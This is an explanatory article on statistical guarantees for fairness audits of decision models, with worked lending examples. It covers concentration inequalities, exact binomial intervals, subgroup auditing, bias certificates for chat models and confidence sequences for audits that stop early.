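# Statistical guarantees of model fairness from samples: concentration inequalities and Bayesian methods

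## What a fairness guarantee from samples says

In statistical fairness auditing, an auditor runs a decision-making model on a sample of cases and infers from its outputs how it treats different groups of people. The model, which may be a few lines of code or a large neural network, takes a person's record and returns a decision, such as whether to offer a job or grant a loan. Auditors can rarely look inside the model and can't run it on everyone who might apply, so their estimates have some error. The methods in this field bound that error, so that a count from the sample supports a statement about a whole population with a known risk of being wrong.

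For example, a lender's model might approve members of group A with probability 0.50 and members of group B with probability 0.42. These group rates, p_A and p_B, differ by 0.08, which is the fairness gap, g. The auditor's rule permits a gap of at most 0.05 (the tolerance, τ), so the model breaks the rule by a margin of 0.03. The auditor knows only the tolerance and the results from a sample of 1,000 applicants from each group, in which the model approved 500 in group A and 420 in group B. The sample rates happen to equal the true rates here, which simplifies the arithmetic, but a second sample of the same size could easily contain 489 and 431 approvals, for an estimated gap of 0.058.

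### Definitions of fairness

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the model to favour members of both groups at about the same rate. As a difference:

|p_A − p_B| ≤ τ, where p_A = Pr[f(X) = 1 | group A] and p_B = Pr[f(X) = 1 | group B]

Here f is the model, X is the record of a randomly drawn person, and 1 stands for a favourable decision. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use this form, and their motivating case is also an outside audit of a credit approval system. The alternative is a ratio:

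p_B / p_A ≥ 0.8

This is the 80% rule, which comes from US employment practice. Under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) compare a minority group with the majority and replace 0.8 with 1 − c, so that the auditor can set the strictness.

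The difference and the ratio can lead to different verdicts. The lending model's approval rates, 0.42 and 0.50, have a ratio of 0.84, which passes the 80% rule, but they differ by 0.08, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05. The reverse can happen when approval rates are low. Rates of 0.03 and 0.06 differ by only 0.03, which is within the tolerance, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails the 80% rule. In such cases, an auditor who has not chosen between the difference and the ratio before sampling can reach either verdict from the same data.

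US law does not settle the choice for a lender, so the tolerance of 0.05 in the lending example is the auditor's own rule, not a legal threshold. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact, which means unequal outcomes without proof of intent. Its rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive part of the employment guidelines. The National Law Review gives November 2026 as the projected date of final action and reports that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

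Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

|q_A − q_B| ≤ τ, where q_A = Pr[f(X) = 1 | group A, Y = 1], and likewise for q_B

The label Y = 1 marks a person who merits the favourable decision, such as an applicant who would repay the loan. A model can satisfy equal opportunity and still break demographic parity. Suppose that 50% of group A and 42% of group B would repay, and that the lender's model approves exactly those people. Both q_A and q_B equal 1, so the equal-opportunity gap is zero, but the gap in approval rates is 0.08. A larger sample could not settle whether such a model is fair.

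Equal opportunity is also harder to audit. The auditor needs the true label of each case, and a lender seldom learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The audit also excludes cases with Y = 0, so the same data provide fewer observations. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that these audits need considerably more samples than audits of demographic parity.

Individual fairness concerns pairs of people. Its strict version requires similar treatment of similar people without exception:

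‖f(v) − f(v′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖v − v′‖ for every pair of people v and v′

In words, two people's outcomes may differ by at most a constant λ times the difference between their records. For a short list of people an auditor can simply check every pair. For a large or continuous population, sampling cannot establish the strict version, because a million well-treated pairs do not rule out a badly treated one. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, therefore state it as a probability:

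Pr[f(V) = f(V′) | V is similar to V′] ≥ 1 − c

Bastani and colleagues weaken the strict version differently. They draw two people at random, similar or not, and require the inequality to hold with probability at least 1 − c. Such pairs are easier to sample, but the requirement may be weak. Two random applicants usually have different records, so the inequality can hold for most pairs whatever the model does. A model could therefore pass while treating near-identical applicants differently. Testing only similar pairs removes this problem, but the auditor may have to wait a long time to find them.

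### Why the model's outputs are enough

Group fairness avoids the difficulty with "every pair" because it concerns averages. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and p_A is simply the average output of the model over group A. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, cover several definitions with one equation between means:

E[f(X) | condition 0] = E[f(X) | condition 1]

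If the conditions are membership of group A and membership of group B, the equation is demographic parity with no tolerance. Adding Y = 1 to both conditions gives equal opportunity. Adding a factor the auditor considers legitimate, such as income bracket, gives parity among people with the same value of that factor.

The average of a random sample approaches the population average as the sample grows, however complicated the function f is. The auditor therefore needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to see the model's outputs for chosen inputs but not its parameters. Each run of the model on one input is a query. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, uses demographic parity because an auditor can estimate it from queries and answers alone. Testing robustness, meaning whether any small change to an input could flip a decision, requires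 a search for the worst input, and Bastani and colleagues say that their sampling method does not apply there.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that auditors estimating a model's fairness gained more from extra queries than from seeing inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate each classifier's fairness gap from 4 to 100 queries. Some auditors saw only the predictions, while others also saw raw scores and hidden layers. With auditor networks of reasonable size, more queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the fairness gap being a difference between two averages of outputs, which means the outputs already contain the information. The classifiers had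 only five input features, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models, but the explanation does not depend on size.

In a separate task in their experiments, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors with black-box access, who saw only yes-or-no decisions, did no better than chance at detecting the swap. Every guarantee from black-box samples assumes that the answers come from the model under audit.

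Some interfaces return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a decision. Pitsiorlas and colleagues rightly treat the gap in average scores between groups as a proxy for the gap in approval rates. Two groups can have equal average scores and unequal approval rates, because a cut-off at 0.5 turns scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike into approvals.

### The parts of the guarantee

A typical guarantee reads: with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the truth. For the fairness gap, with ĝ as its estimate:

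Pr[|ĝ − g| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

The radius ε is half the width of the interval around the estimate, and the failure probability δ is the largest allowed chance that the procedure yields a false statement. Concentration inequalities, theorems that bound the probability that a sample average lies far from the true average, are used to calculate ε from δ and the number of samples.

The true gap g is unknown but fixed, as are the model, the population and δ, which the auditor chooses in advance. Only the draw of cases is random, along with everything the auditor computes from it, most importantly ĝ. (If the auditor lets the data decide when to stop, the number of cases is random too.) Bastani and colleagues make this explicit by writing the random draws beneath the probability sign. If an auditor repeated the whole lending audit many times with δ = 0.05, drawing 2,000 fresh applicants each time, the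 estimate might be 0.08 in one audit and 0.058 in another. It would lie within ε of the true gap in at least 95% of the audits, although the estimate from any one completed audit either lies within ε or does not.

Frequentists define probability as the long-run share of repetitions in which something happens. The fairness gap is fixed, so a frequentist probability describes the sampling procedure rather than the gap. Bayesians define probability as a degree of belief given the evidence, so an auditor who starts with a prior belief about the gap can use the one sample drawn to state how probable it is that the gap exceeds 0.05.

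VeriFair's theorem bounds the chance of a wrong verdict on whatever program the auditor submits. Bastani and colleagues, who ran the tool with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, instead describe this figure as the probability that a program verified as fair is actually unfair. The two probabilities are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models with a failure probability of δ = 0.05, and 980 of them are unfair. The procedure may wrongly clear 5% of the unfair models, which is 49, and correctly clear 19 of the 20 fair ones. Then 49 of the 68 "fair" verdicts are wrong, or 72%, even though no audit had more than a 5% chance of a wrong verdict. The distinction matters at δ = 0.05, though it hardly matters in practice at 10⁻¹⁰.

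### Where the cases come from

The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the cases, because a fairness gap depends on the population as well as the model. The cases may come from a population model, which is a program or distribution from which the auditor draws artificial people. In an example from Albarghouthi and colleagues, the population model generates an ethnicity, a college rank and years of experience for each job applicant, and it makes the college rank of the protected group five places worse. The hiring program never reads ethnicity, but it fails the ratio test at a threshold of 0.9 because it gives weight to college rank. Without the five-place adjustment in the population model, the same hiring program favours both groups equally.

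A population model can supply unlimited samples. To sample one group, VeriFair discards draws outside it, and in one set of tests it kept about a fifth of its draws. An auditor can also generate people who do not appear in any record, such as a woman whose college attendance follows the pattern for men, to test whether gender affects the decision other than through college attendance. Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting the population model to real data with a generative model. If the fit is poor, the guarantee still holds for the artificial population, but neither ε nor δ measures how much that population differs from the lender's actual applicants.

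An audit pool is a finite set of real cases. In the pool that *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes, each entry holds a text, a protected attribute, a true label and an identifier that prevents the auditor from querying the same case twice. Pitsiorlas and colleagues apply their verdicts only to the pool, not to an unobserved population beyond it. If the lending auditor's 2,000 applicants are the whole pool, the auditor has queried everyone, so 0.08 is the pool's exact gap and needs no ε or δ. If the 2,000 are random draws from a larger population, 0.08 is an estimate and needs both.

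The auditor can also watch a stream of live decisions. Chugg and colleagues model this as two sequences of predictions, one for each group. A stream shows how the deployed model treats real applicants, but it leaves out anyone deterred from applying by the lender's reputation. Bastani and colleagues note that their method can run on live arrivals when no population model is available. However, an unfair model may decide real cases for some time before the auditor detects the unfairness.

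### Intervals, verdicts and alarms

The simplest result of an audit is an interval, ĝ ± ε. With ε = 0.04, the lending auditor's interval runs from 0.04 to 0.12. This includes the tolerance of 0.05, so the model might or might not satisfy the rule. With ε = 0.02, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.10, entirely above the tolerance. In both cases, the probability that the interval misses the true gap is at most δ.

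Many auditors want a verdict of "fair" or "unfair". VeriFair keeps sampling until the interval around its estimate of the gap lies entirely on one side of the threshold, then returns a verdict. The chance of a mistake in either direction is at most δ. How long this takes depends largely on how far the model's gap is from the threshold. If the threshold is 0.05, a model with a gap of exactly 0.05 might never get a verdict, since the interval never shrinks to a point. In practice the query budget runs out first, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that audits of models near the threshold were often inconclusive. FairSquare, a tool by Albarghouthi and colleagues, computes bounds on the probabilities from the program itself instead of sampling, but its guarantees also exclude models exactly at the threshold.

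An alarm is more one-sided. Chugg and colleagues have the auditor monitor the stream and stop once there is enough evidence of unfairness. If the model is fair, then

Pr[the alarm sounds at any time] ≤ δ

however long the auditor keeps watching. Silence certifies nothing, because the model may be fair or the evidence may still be too thin. Much also depends on what counts as fair. The basic version of their test takes fairness to mean exactly equal rates, so with enough data even a gap of 0.01 will set off the alarm. For the lender, whose rule permits 0.05, the auditor needs the extended version, which tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance.

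## Bounding the error with a fixed number of samples

An auditor who fixes the number of cases in advance can work out the radius ε before running a single query. The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It requires only that the cases be independent and that every outcome lie within a known range. Approvals and refusals, counted as 1 and 0, always do. If p̂ is the share of approvals among n random members of a group whose true rate is p, then

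Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

where exp(x) stands for e to the power x. With ε = 0.05 and 100 cases, the right-hand side is 1.21, which is no limit at all, because no probability exceeds 1. With 1,000 cases it is 0.013, and with 2,000 it is 0.00009.

### Why the inequality holds

The proof starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative can reach c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Let S be the number of approvals minus the expected number, np. Markov's inequality is weak when applied to errors directly, but much stronger when applied to the exponential of S. For any λ above zero,

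Pr[S ≥ nε] ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λS)]

Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (2024) present this step as the basis of all Chernoff bounds, a family that includes Hoeffding's inequality. Gerbessiotis (2025) collects the many variants, with proofs, in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*.

Because the cases are independent, the average on the right splits into a product of n factors, one per case. Hoeffding's lemma, as stated in TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality*, shows that the factor is at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8) for a variable with mean zero that stays between a and b. For an approval decision, b − a = 1, so the bound is exp(λ²/8). If the rate is exactly 0.5, each case contributes +½ or −½ to S with equal probability. Its factor is then the average of exp(λ/2) and exp(−λ/2), and comparing Taylor series shows that this is at most exp(λ²/8). The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's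 *Hoeffding's inequality, Hoeffding-Chernoff inequality* uses the same comparison.

Multiplying the factors gives a bound of exp(−λnε + nλ²/8). The auditor can choose λ, and λ = 4ε gives the smallest bound, exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, so the probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2exp(−2nε²).

### What precision costs

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving gives the radius for a given sample, or the sample for a given radius:

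ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Halving the radius takes four times as many cases, and a radius ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. Reducing the failure probability takes far fewer extra cases because it sits inside a logarithm. For a radius of 0.015, the formula requires 9,738 cases at δ = 0.025 and 52,709 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the level at which VeriFair ran. Having 5.4 times as many cases therefore makes the failure probability 250 million times smaller.

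The logarithm comes from the exponential in the proof. Chebyshev's inequality, an older bound that uses only the variance, has no logarithm. In a comparison by the University of British Columbia, cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.00001 widens Chebyshev's radius from 3.2 to 316 standard errors, while the Chernoff-type radius for normally distributed data grows from 2.2 to 4.8.

The experiments in *Audit Me If You Can* allow a rough check of the inverse-square relation on language models. The paper measures fairness as the difference between two groups in how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. With stratified sampling, which draws set shares of the sample from each group, the average error on a set of online comments fell below 0.05 after 452 queries and below 0.02 after 5,956. On a set of biographies, the counts were 212 and 1,748. The inverse-square relation predicts that the stricter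 target requires 6.25 times as many queries, but the observed ratios are about 13 and 8. However, the counts varied a lot between runs, and the predicted 2,825 and 1,325 queries both lie within the paper's 95% intervals.

### The lending example

The lending auditor has two rates to bound. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each interval fails with probability at most 0.025, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.05. With 1,000 applicants per group, the radius is 0.047 for each rate. The errors in the two rates may have opposite signs, so the radii add, and the estimated gap is 0.08 ± 0.094, which gives an interval from −0.014 to 0.174. The model may slightly favour group B, or its gap may be more than three times the tolerance, so the auditor can't tell whether the model meets the tolerance.

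For the interval to start at the tolerance of 0.05, the radius of the gap must equal the margin of 0.03, which means a radius of 0.015 per group and about 9,740 cases from each. This is optimistic because it assumes a sample gap of 0.08, and the sample gap falls below the true gap about half the time. If it is 0.075, the interval starts at 0.045 and the auditor cannot conclude that the true gap exceeds the tolerance. To have a 95% chance of reaching that conclusion by this calculation, the auditor needs a radius of half the margin, which takes about 38,950 cases per group. The auditor does not know the margin beforehand, and cannot keep adding cases until the interval clears the tolerance, because the inequality holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

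Some of this cost is avoidable. Adding the two radii allows for the case where both rates are off by the full amount in opposite directions, which is very unlikely. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for a sum S of independent terms in which term i lies between aᵢ and bᵢ:

Pr[|S − E[S]| ≥ t] ≤ 2 · exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

The estimated gap is such a sum, because each approval in group A adds 1/n to it and each approval in group B subtracts 1/n. The squares of the 2n widths add up to 2/n, so the bound becomes 2 · exp(−nt²). With δ = 0.05, the same 2,000 applicants now give 0.08 ± 0.061, and a radius of 0.03 takes about 4,100 cases per group. This tighter bound applies only to differences. Bastani and colleagues bound each group's rate separately, which requires more samples but also works for the 80% rule and other formulas built from several rates.

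### Tighter bounds for yes-or-no decisions

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the outcomes and ignores how much they actually vary. A yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a rate of 0.5 but only 0.029 at a rate of 0.03. A lender that approves 3% of applicants produces long runs of refusals, and the sample rate moves little from one sample to the next. Bernstein-type bounds take advantage of this. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the one-sided form, with V for the variance:

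Pr[p̂ ≥ p + ε] ≤ exp(−nε² / (2V + 2εb))

The constant b limits how extreme a single outcome can be, and b = 1/3 is enough for yes-or-no decisions. At a rate of 0.5, the bound is slightly weaker than Hoeffding's. At a rate of 0.03, a radius of 0.015 requires about 1,330 cases, compared with 9,740 under Hoeffding's bound.

But V depends on p, which the auditor is trying to estimate. The auditor can estimate the variance from the same sample and accept a somewhat wider interval. For yes-or-no decisions, a better solution is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the count. It contains every rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. In the example of 500 approvals among 1,000 members of group A, let δ = 0.025. If the true rate were 0.464, the chance of 500 or more approvals would be 0.0125, which is half of δ, so the auditor discards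 all lower rates. The upper end is 0.536 by the same reasoning, and the radius is 0.036.

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.025, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Radius at a rate of 0.50 | Radius at a rate of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Bernstein, variance known | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.036 | about 0.013 |

For the lender, the Clopper–Pearson intervals of the two groups put the gap between about 0.01 and 0.15. The auditor can now conclude that the model favours group A, but still cannot conclude that it breaks the rule. Reaching a radius of 0.015 per group takes about 5,650 cases instead of 9,740.

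Clopper–Pearson intervals are conservative: they contain the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level. Approvals come in whole numbers, so the tail probabilities rarely match δ exactly, and the method makes the interval wider rather than narrower. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked this by simulation in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 outcomes for each of 11 true rates between 0 and 1, and for every rate the 95% intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time. The method does not apply when the interface returns scores between 0 and 1, but Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds do.

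### Sampling from a finite pool

None of these formulas depends on the size of the population. Many people find this counter-intuitive, according to lecture notes from Dartmouth, which give the example that estimating the share of vegetarians to within one percentage point requires sampling no more people in New York City than elsewhere. Likewise, auditing a lender with ten million applicants requires no larger a sample than auditing one with a hundred thousand.

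Size does matter when the sample makes up a large part of an audit pool. If the auditor never queries the same case twice, each draw also reduces the number of cases that remain unknown. Hoeffding's bound remains valid for such sampling without replacement, and a refinement called Serfling's inequality multiplies the radius by

√(1 − (n − 1)/N)

where N is the number of group members in the pool. If the lender's pool holds 2,000 members of each group and the auditor queries 1,000 of them, the radius falls from 0.047 to 0.033. In a pool of 10,000 per group, a radius of 0.015 takes about 4,930 cases instead of 9,740. In a pool of a million it takes about 9,640, so the correction is hardly worth making. For yes-or-no decisions the auditor can again do better with exact intervals, this time from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

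### Several groups

With k groups, the union bound divides the total failure probability by k, and the sample size for each group becomes

n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

The number of cases needed per group grows logarithmically with the number of groups, k. With a total δ of 0.05 and a radius of 0.015, the auditor needs 9,738 cases per group for 2 groups, 13,314 for 10 and 18,431 for 100. If nobody belongs to two groups, each group needs its own cases, so the total number of cases still grows roughly in proportion to k.

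The smallest group usually decides what an audit costs. If a group makes up 2% of applicants and the auditor draws from the stream at random, collecting 9,738 of its members takes about 487,000 applicants. An auditor who can pick the group before querying avoids most of those queries, but still has to find the people. Extra data on the larger group is no substitute. With 10,000 cases from group A and 100 from group B, the radii are 0.015 and 0.148, and no number of further cases from A can bring their sum below 0.148. (A hierarchical Bayesian model can borrow information from the other groups, if the auditor is willing to assume that they resemble the small one.)

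### Subgroups too numerous to list

An audit of a few broad groups can miss serious unfairness within them. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that favours only black men and white women. The classifier favours half of each race and half of each gender, so separate audits by race and gender find no gap, even though it favours every black man and no black woman. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports later experiments in which common methods for making models fair often satisfied fairness constraints for each single attribute while violating them substantially for combinations of attributes.

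The auditor cannot demand parity for every conceivable subgroup. The people whom a lender refuses are themselves a subgroup, with an approval rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the audit to a structured collection of subgroups that protected attributes define, such as all combinations of race, sex and disability. They also weight each violation by the size of the subgroup:

(share of the population in the subgroup) × |subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

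Here γ is the largest weighted difference that the rule allows. The weighting is necessary because we cannot learn much about a subgroup of three people from any sample of reasonable size, but it weakens the protection for small subgroups. If the lender approves 46% of applicants overall and γ is 0.01, the model could reject every member of a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants and still pass, since 0.02 × 0.46 is 0.0092, which is below γ.

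With this definition, the number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of groups. Combining d yes-or-no attributes gives 2^d groups, and the logarithm in the union bound turns 2^d into a multiple of d. Kearns and colleagues put the number of cases needed on the order of d/ε². For d = 18, there are 262,144 groups. If the auditor needs one average over the whole sample for each group, a radius of 0.015 takes about 36,000 cases, 3.7 times as many as for two groups. The same sample can be used for all the groups because each person belongs to many of them.

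The union bound fails when the collection of subgroups is infinite, for example when each subgroup consists of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cut-off. Uniform convergence instead guarantees that the sample estimates are close to the truth for all subgroups in the collection at once. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample size it requires grows in proportion to the collection's VC dimension divided by ε². The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people from which the subgroups can pick out every possible subset. For weighted sums of 18 attributes it is 19, even though the collection is infinite. Because the guarantee covers every subgroup, the auditor may search the data for the worst one and report its estimate from the same data.

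Searching for an unfair subgroup is the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which here means predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes alone more accurately than chance. In their race and gender example, the model favours half the population, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Predicting a favourable decision for black men and nobody else is right 75% of the time, since it errs only on white women. A subgroup that the model treats differently therefore gives a useful predictor of its decisions, and a useful predictor identifies a subgroup that the model treats differently.

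Weak agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, and therefore so is auditing. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some populations no polynomial-time algorithm can audit all combinations of attributes. An auditor may have enough data to identify an unfair subgroup but not enough computing time to do so.

The same equivalence lets the auditor search for subgroups with ordinary machine learning. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for subgroups with unequal false positive rates in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and found that it worked well enough both to audit classifiers and to train fairer ones. If the search finds a badly treated subgroup, the auditor can confirm it on a fresh sample with a single interval. But if it finds nothing, the model may be fair or the search may have missed a badly treated subgroup,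 and no δ bounds the probability of such a miss.

### Certificates for language models

Fixed-sample bounds require only a model's answers, so they also apply to large language models. Chaudhary and colleagues issued certificates for nine chat models, all since superseded, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each certificate covers a pair of prompts that differ only in the gender or race of the person they mention. The auditor draws a random string of 100 tokens, puts it before both prompts, and has an automatic detector label the pair of answers as biased or unbiased. After 50 draws, a Clopper–Pearson interval bounds the probability of an unbiased pair with 95% confidence. This is closer to individual fairness than to demographic parity because it compares how the model treats two nearly identical inputs.

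The test covered 250 prompt sets on gender, built from sentences about professions, and 48 on race, built from stereotypes. On gender, every model's certificate had an average lower bound of 0.92 or 0.93 and an average upper bound of 1.0. The models differed more on race. Vicuna-13B had average bounds of 0.71 and 0.92, Llama-2-7B had 0.79 and 0.96, and Vicuna-7B had 0.85 and 0.97. The other six models had average lower bounds of at least 0.91. Prefixes meant to bypass safety training produced much lower bounds for some models.

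The frequent lower bound of 0.93 reflects the sample size more than the models. If all 50 pairs are unbiased, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.025 to the power 1/50, which is 0.929. No model can score higher with 50 draws, so the certificates cannot distinguish a model that gives a biased pair once in a hundred draws from one that never does. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the average bounds changed little beyond 50 samples, but certifying a probability of at least 0.99 would require about 370 unbiased pairs in a row.

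Each certificate also has its own 5% chance of missing the true value, so up to 12 or 13 of the 250 on gender can be expected to miss it. For all 250 to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the union bound would require δ = 0.0002 for each, and the best possible lower bound from 50 draws would drop from 0.93 to 0.83.

The certificates bound how often the detector finds bias, but the detector agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 76% of 490 pairs of answers to the gender prompts. More draws narrow the interval around the detector's rate but do not bring that rate closer to the rate human annotators would find. A follow-up, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), certifies the probability that a model answers questions correctly in precision medicine and in general question answering.

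## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance has to guess the margin. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.025 for each group, shrinking the radius of the interval around the gap to the size of the margin takes about 880 cases per group for a margin of 0.10 and 87,600 for a margin of 0.01. If the auditor plans for a margin of 0.01 and the lender's gap turns out to be 0.15, the audit uses a hundred times as many queries as it needed. If the auditor instead plans for 0.10 and the gap is 0.06, the audit will probably end without a verdict.

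Real audits vary just as much. With a tolerance of 0.05, Pitsiorlas and colleagues needed an average of 191 queries for a model with a gap of 0.17 and 2,349 for one with a gap of 0.09. Even for the first model, the standard deviation between runs was 215 queries.

One solution is to query one case at a time, recompute the interval after each, and stop once it lies entirely on one side of the tolerance. This works only if the intervals are wider than Hoeffding's.

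### Why repeated looks break a fixed-sample interval

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large error at a single sample size chosen in advance. An auditor who checks the results after every case has many chances to encounter a large error, and stopping as soon as the evidence seems sufficient makes the audit more likely to end on one. Even with only ten equally spaced checks of normally distributed data, at least one of the ordinary 95% intervals misses the true value about 19% of the time.

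*Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) simulates the problem with 1,000 random walks. Each walk tracks an accumulated error, such as the number of approvals so far minus the expected number. At any single sample size, at most 5% of walks should lie above the Hoeffding boundary for a failure probability of 0.05, but about 25% crossed it at some point before 100,000 steps.

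If sampling continues forever, every walk crosses with probability 1. When a sample grows tenfold, nine-tenths of its cases are new, so the new error depends only weakly on the old one. Hoeffding's radius shrinks at the same rate as the typical error, so each tenfold increase gives roughly the same chance of crossing, and unlimited sampling allows infinitely many such increases.

Suppose the lender's gap is exactly 0.05, which the rule permits. An auditor who keeps sampling until a fixed-sample interval lies above 0.05 will eventually accuse the lender of breaking the rule. This could take a very long time if the interval uses the sum of two Hoeffding radii, which is very conservative, but it happens much sooner with tighter intervals. Companies that compare two versions of a website face the same problem when they watch the results come in. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform,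 nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, note that such monitoring substantially increases the rate of false positives.

### Spreading the failure probability over the looks

If the auditor chooses the number of looks in advance, the union bound restores the guarantee. With ten looks, each gets a tenth of δ, and the radius at 1,000 cases grows from 0.047 to 0.058.

An auditor with no planned last look can give later looks smaller and smaller shares. If the look after n cases gets δ/(2n²), the shares add up to about 0.82δ, however long the audit lasts. Putting this share into Hoeffding's formula gives

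ε = √(ln(4n²/δ) / (2n))

At 1,000 cases and δ = 0.025 the radius is 0.097, and a radius of 0.015 takes about 60,200 cases instead of 9,740.

Much of this cost is waste. The union bound treats the looks after 1,000 and 1,001 cases as two separate chances of error, although they share 1,000 cases. The inequality of Zhao and colleagues avoids most of the waste, and its form follows from three steps:

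1. Divide the possible sample sizes into stretches, each ending at 1.1 times the size at which it began. There are about 73 stretches up to 1,000 cases and 145 up to a million.
2. Bound the largest error within each stretch, instead of the error at each look.
3. Give the k-th stretch a share of δ proportional to 1/k^1.09. These shares have a finite sum, so the total stays within δ.

Step 2 costs little because Hoeffding's proof already covers it. Let S again be the number of approvals minus the expected number, and suppose that S reaches some level x partway through a stretch. The remaining cases add errors that average zero, and because the exponential function is convex, adding them cannot lower the average of exp(λS). Every such run therefore contributes at least as much to the average as if S had finished the stretch at x. It follows that

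Pr[S reaches x at any point up to m cases] ≤ exp(−2x²/m)

which is the same limit as for a single look at m cases. The boundary rises during the stretch and the proof uses its lowest value, so some precision is lost, but with stretches this short the loss is small.

The double logarithm comes from step 3. The number of stretches up to n grows like ln n, so the share of the current stretch is roughly 1/ln n, and Hoeffding's formula takes the logarithm of that share. Bastani and colleagues use the result in this form:

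ε(δ, n) = √( [0.6 · ln(L + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)] / n ), where L = ln n / ln 1.1

The 24 is 2 times 12. The 2 covers estimates that are too high and those that are too low, and the 12 is the sum of 1/k^1.09 over all stretches, rounded up. With δ = 0.025, the radius at 1,000 cases is 0.080. Reaching a radius of 0.015 takes about 29,500 cases per group, which is three times as many as a single look requires and half as many as the union bound over every look requires.

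The double-logarithm term hardly grows, contributing 2.6 to the numerator at 1,000 cases and 3.0 at a million. But no method can eliminate it. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on how far random walks stray, implies that some walks are certain to cross any boundary that grows more slowly than √(½ · n · ln ln n).

None of the 1,000 simulated walks crossed the new boundary. To check whether the boundary was much higher than necessary, Zhao and colleagues used it to decide whether the average of a two-valued variable was positive or negative. Halving the boundary made the test about four times faster, but accuracy dropped below the required 95%, especially for averages close to zero.

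### Confidence sequences

A series of intervals that all contain the true value at once, with a stated probability, is a confidence sequence. Howard and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. If Cₙ is the interval after n cases, the two kinds of guarantee are:

Fixed-sample interval: for every n, Pr[g is in Cₙ] ≥ 1 − δ

Confidence sequence: Pr[for every n, g is in Cₙ] ≥ 1 − δ

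A confidence sequence's guarantee differs from the fixed-sample one only in that "for every n" moves inside the probability, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out. With fixed-sample intervals, the interval at each n may miss the true value in a different 5% of audits, so almost every audit may contain a miss at some sample size. With a confidence sequence, at least 95% of audits contain no miss at any sample size.

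Such a sequence is valid under every stopping rule, and no weaker guarantee would be. Zhao and colleagues prove this by considering the worst possible rule, which stops the audit at the first interval that misses the true gap. The guarantee holds under this rule only if the probability of any miss is at most δ. Howard and colleagues add that the guarantee also covers sample sizes chosen in hindsight. The auditor can therefore publish an interim result, pause when funding runs out, and resume when there is more. The auditor can also keep only the overlap of all the intervals so far, since the true gap lies in every one of them except with probability at most δ.

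Howard and colleagues prove tighter sequences than the one in VeriFair. For yes-or-no decisions, one of them has the radius

ε = 0.85 · √( [ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)] / n )

Another one lets the auditor choose the sample size at which it is tightest, by means of a constant ρ:

ε = √( (v + ρ) · ln[(v + ρ)/(δ²ρ)] ) / n, where v = n/4

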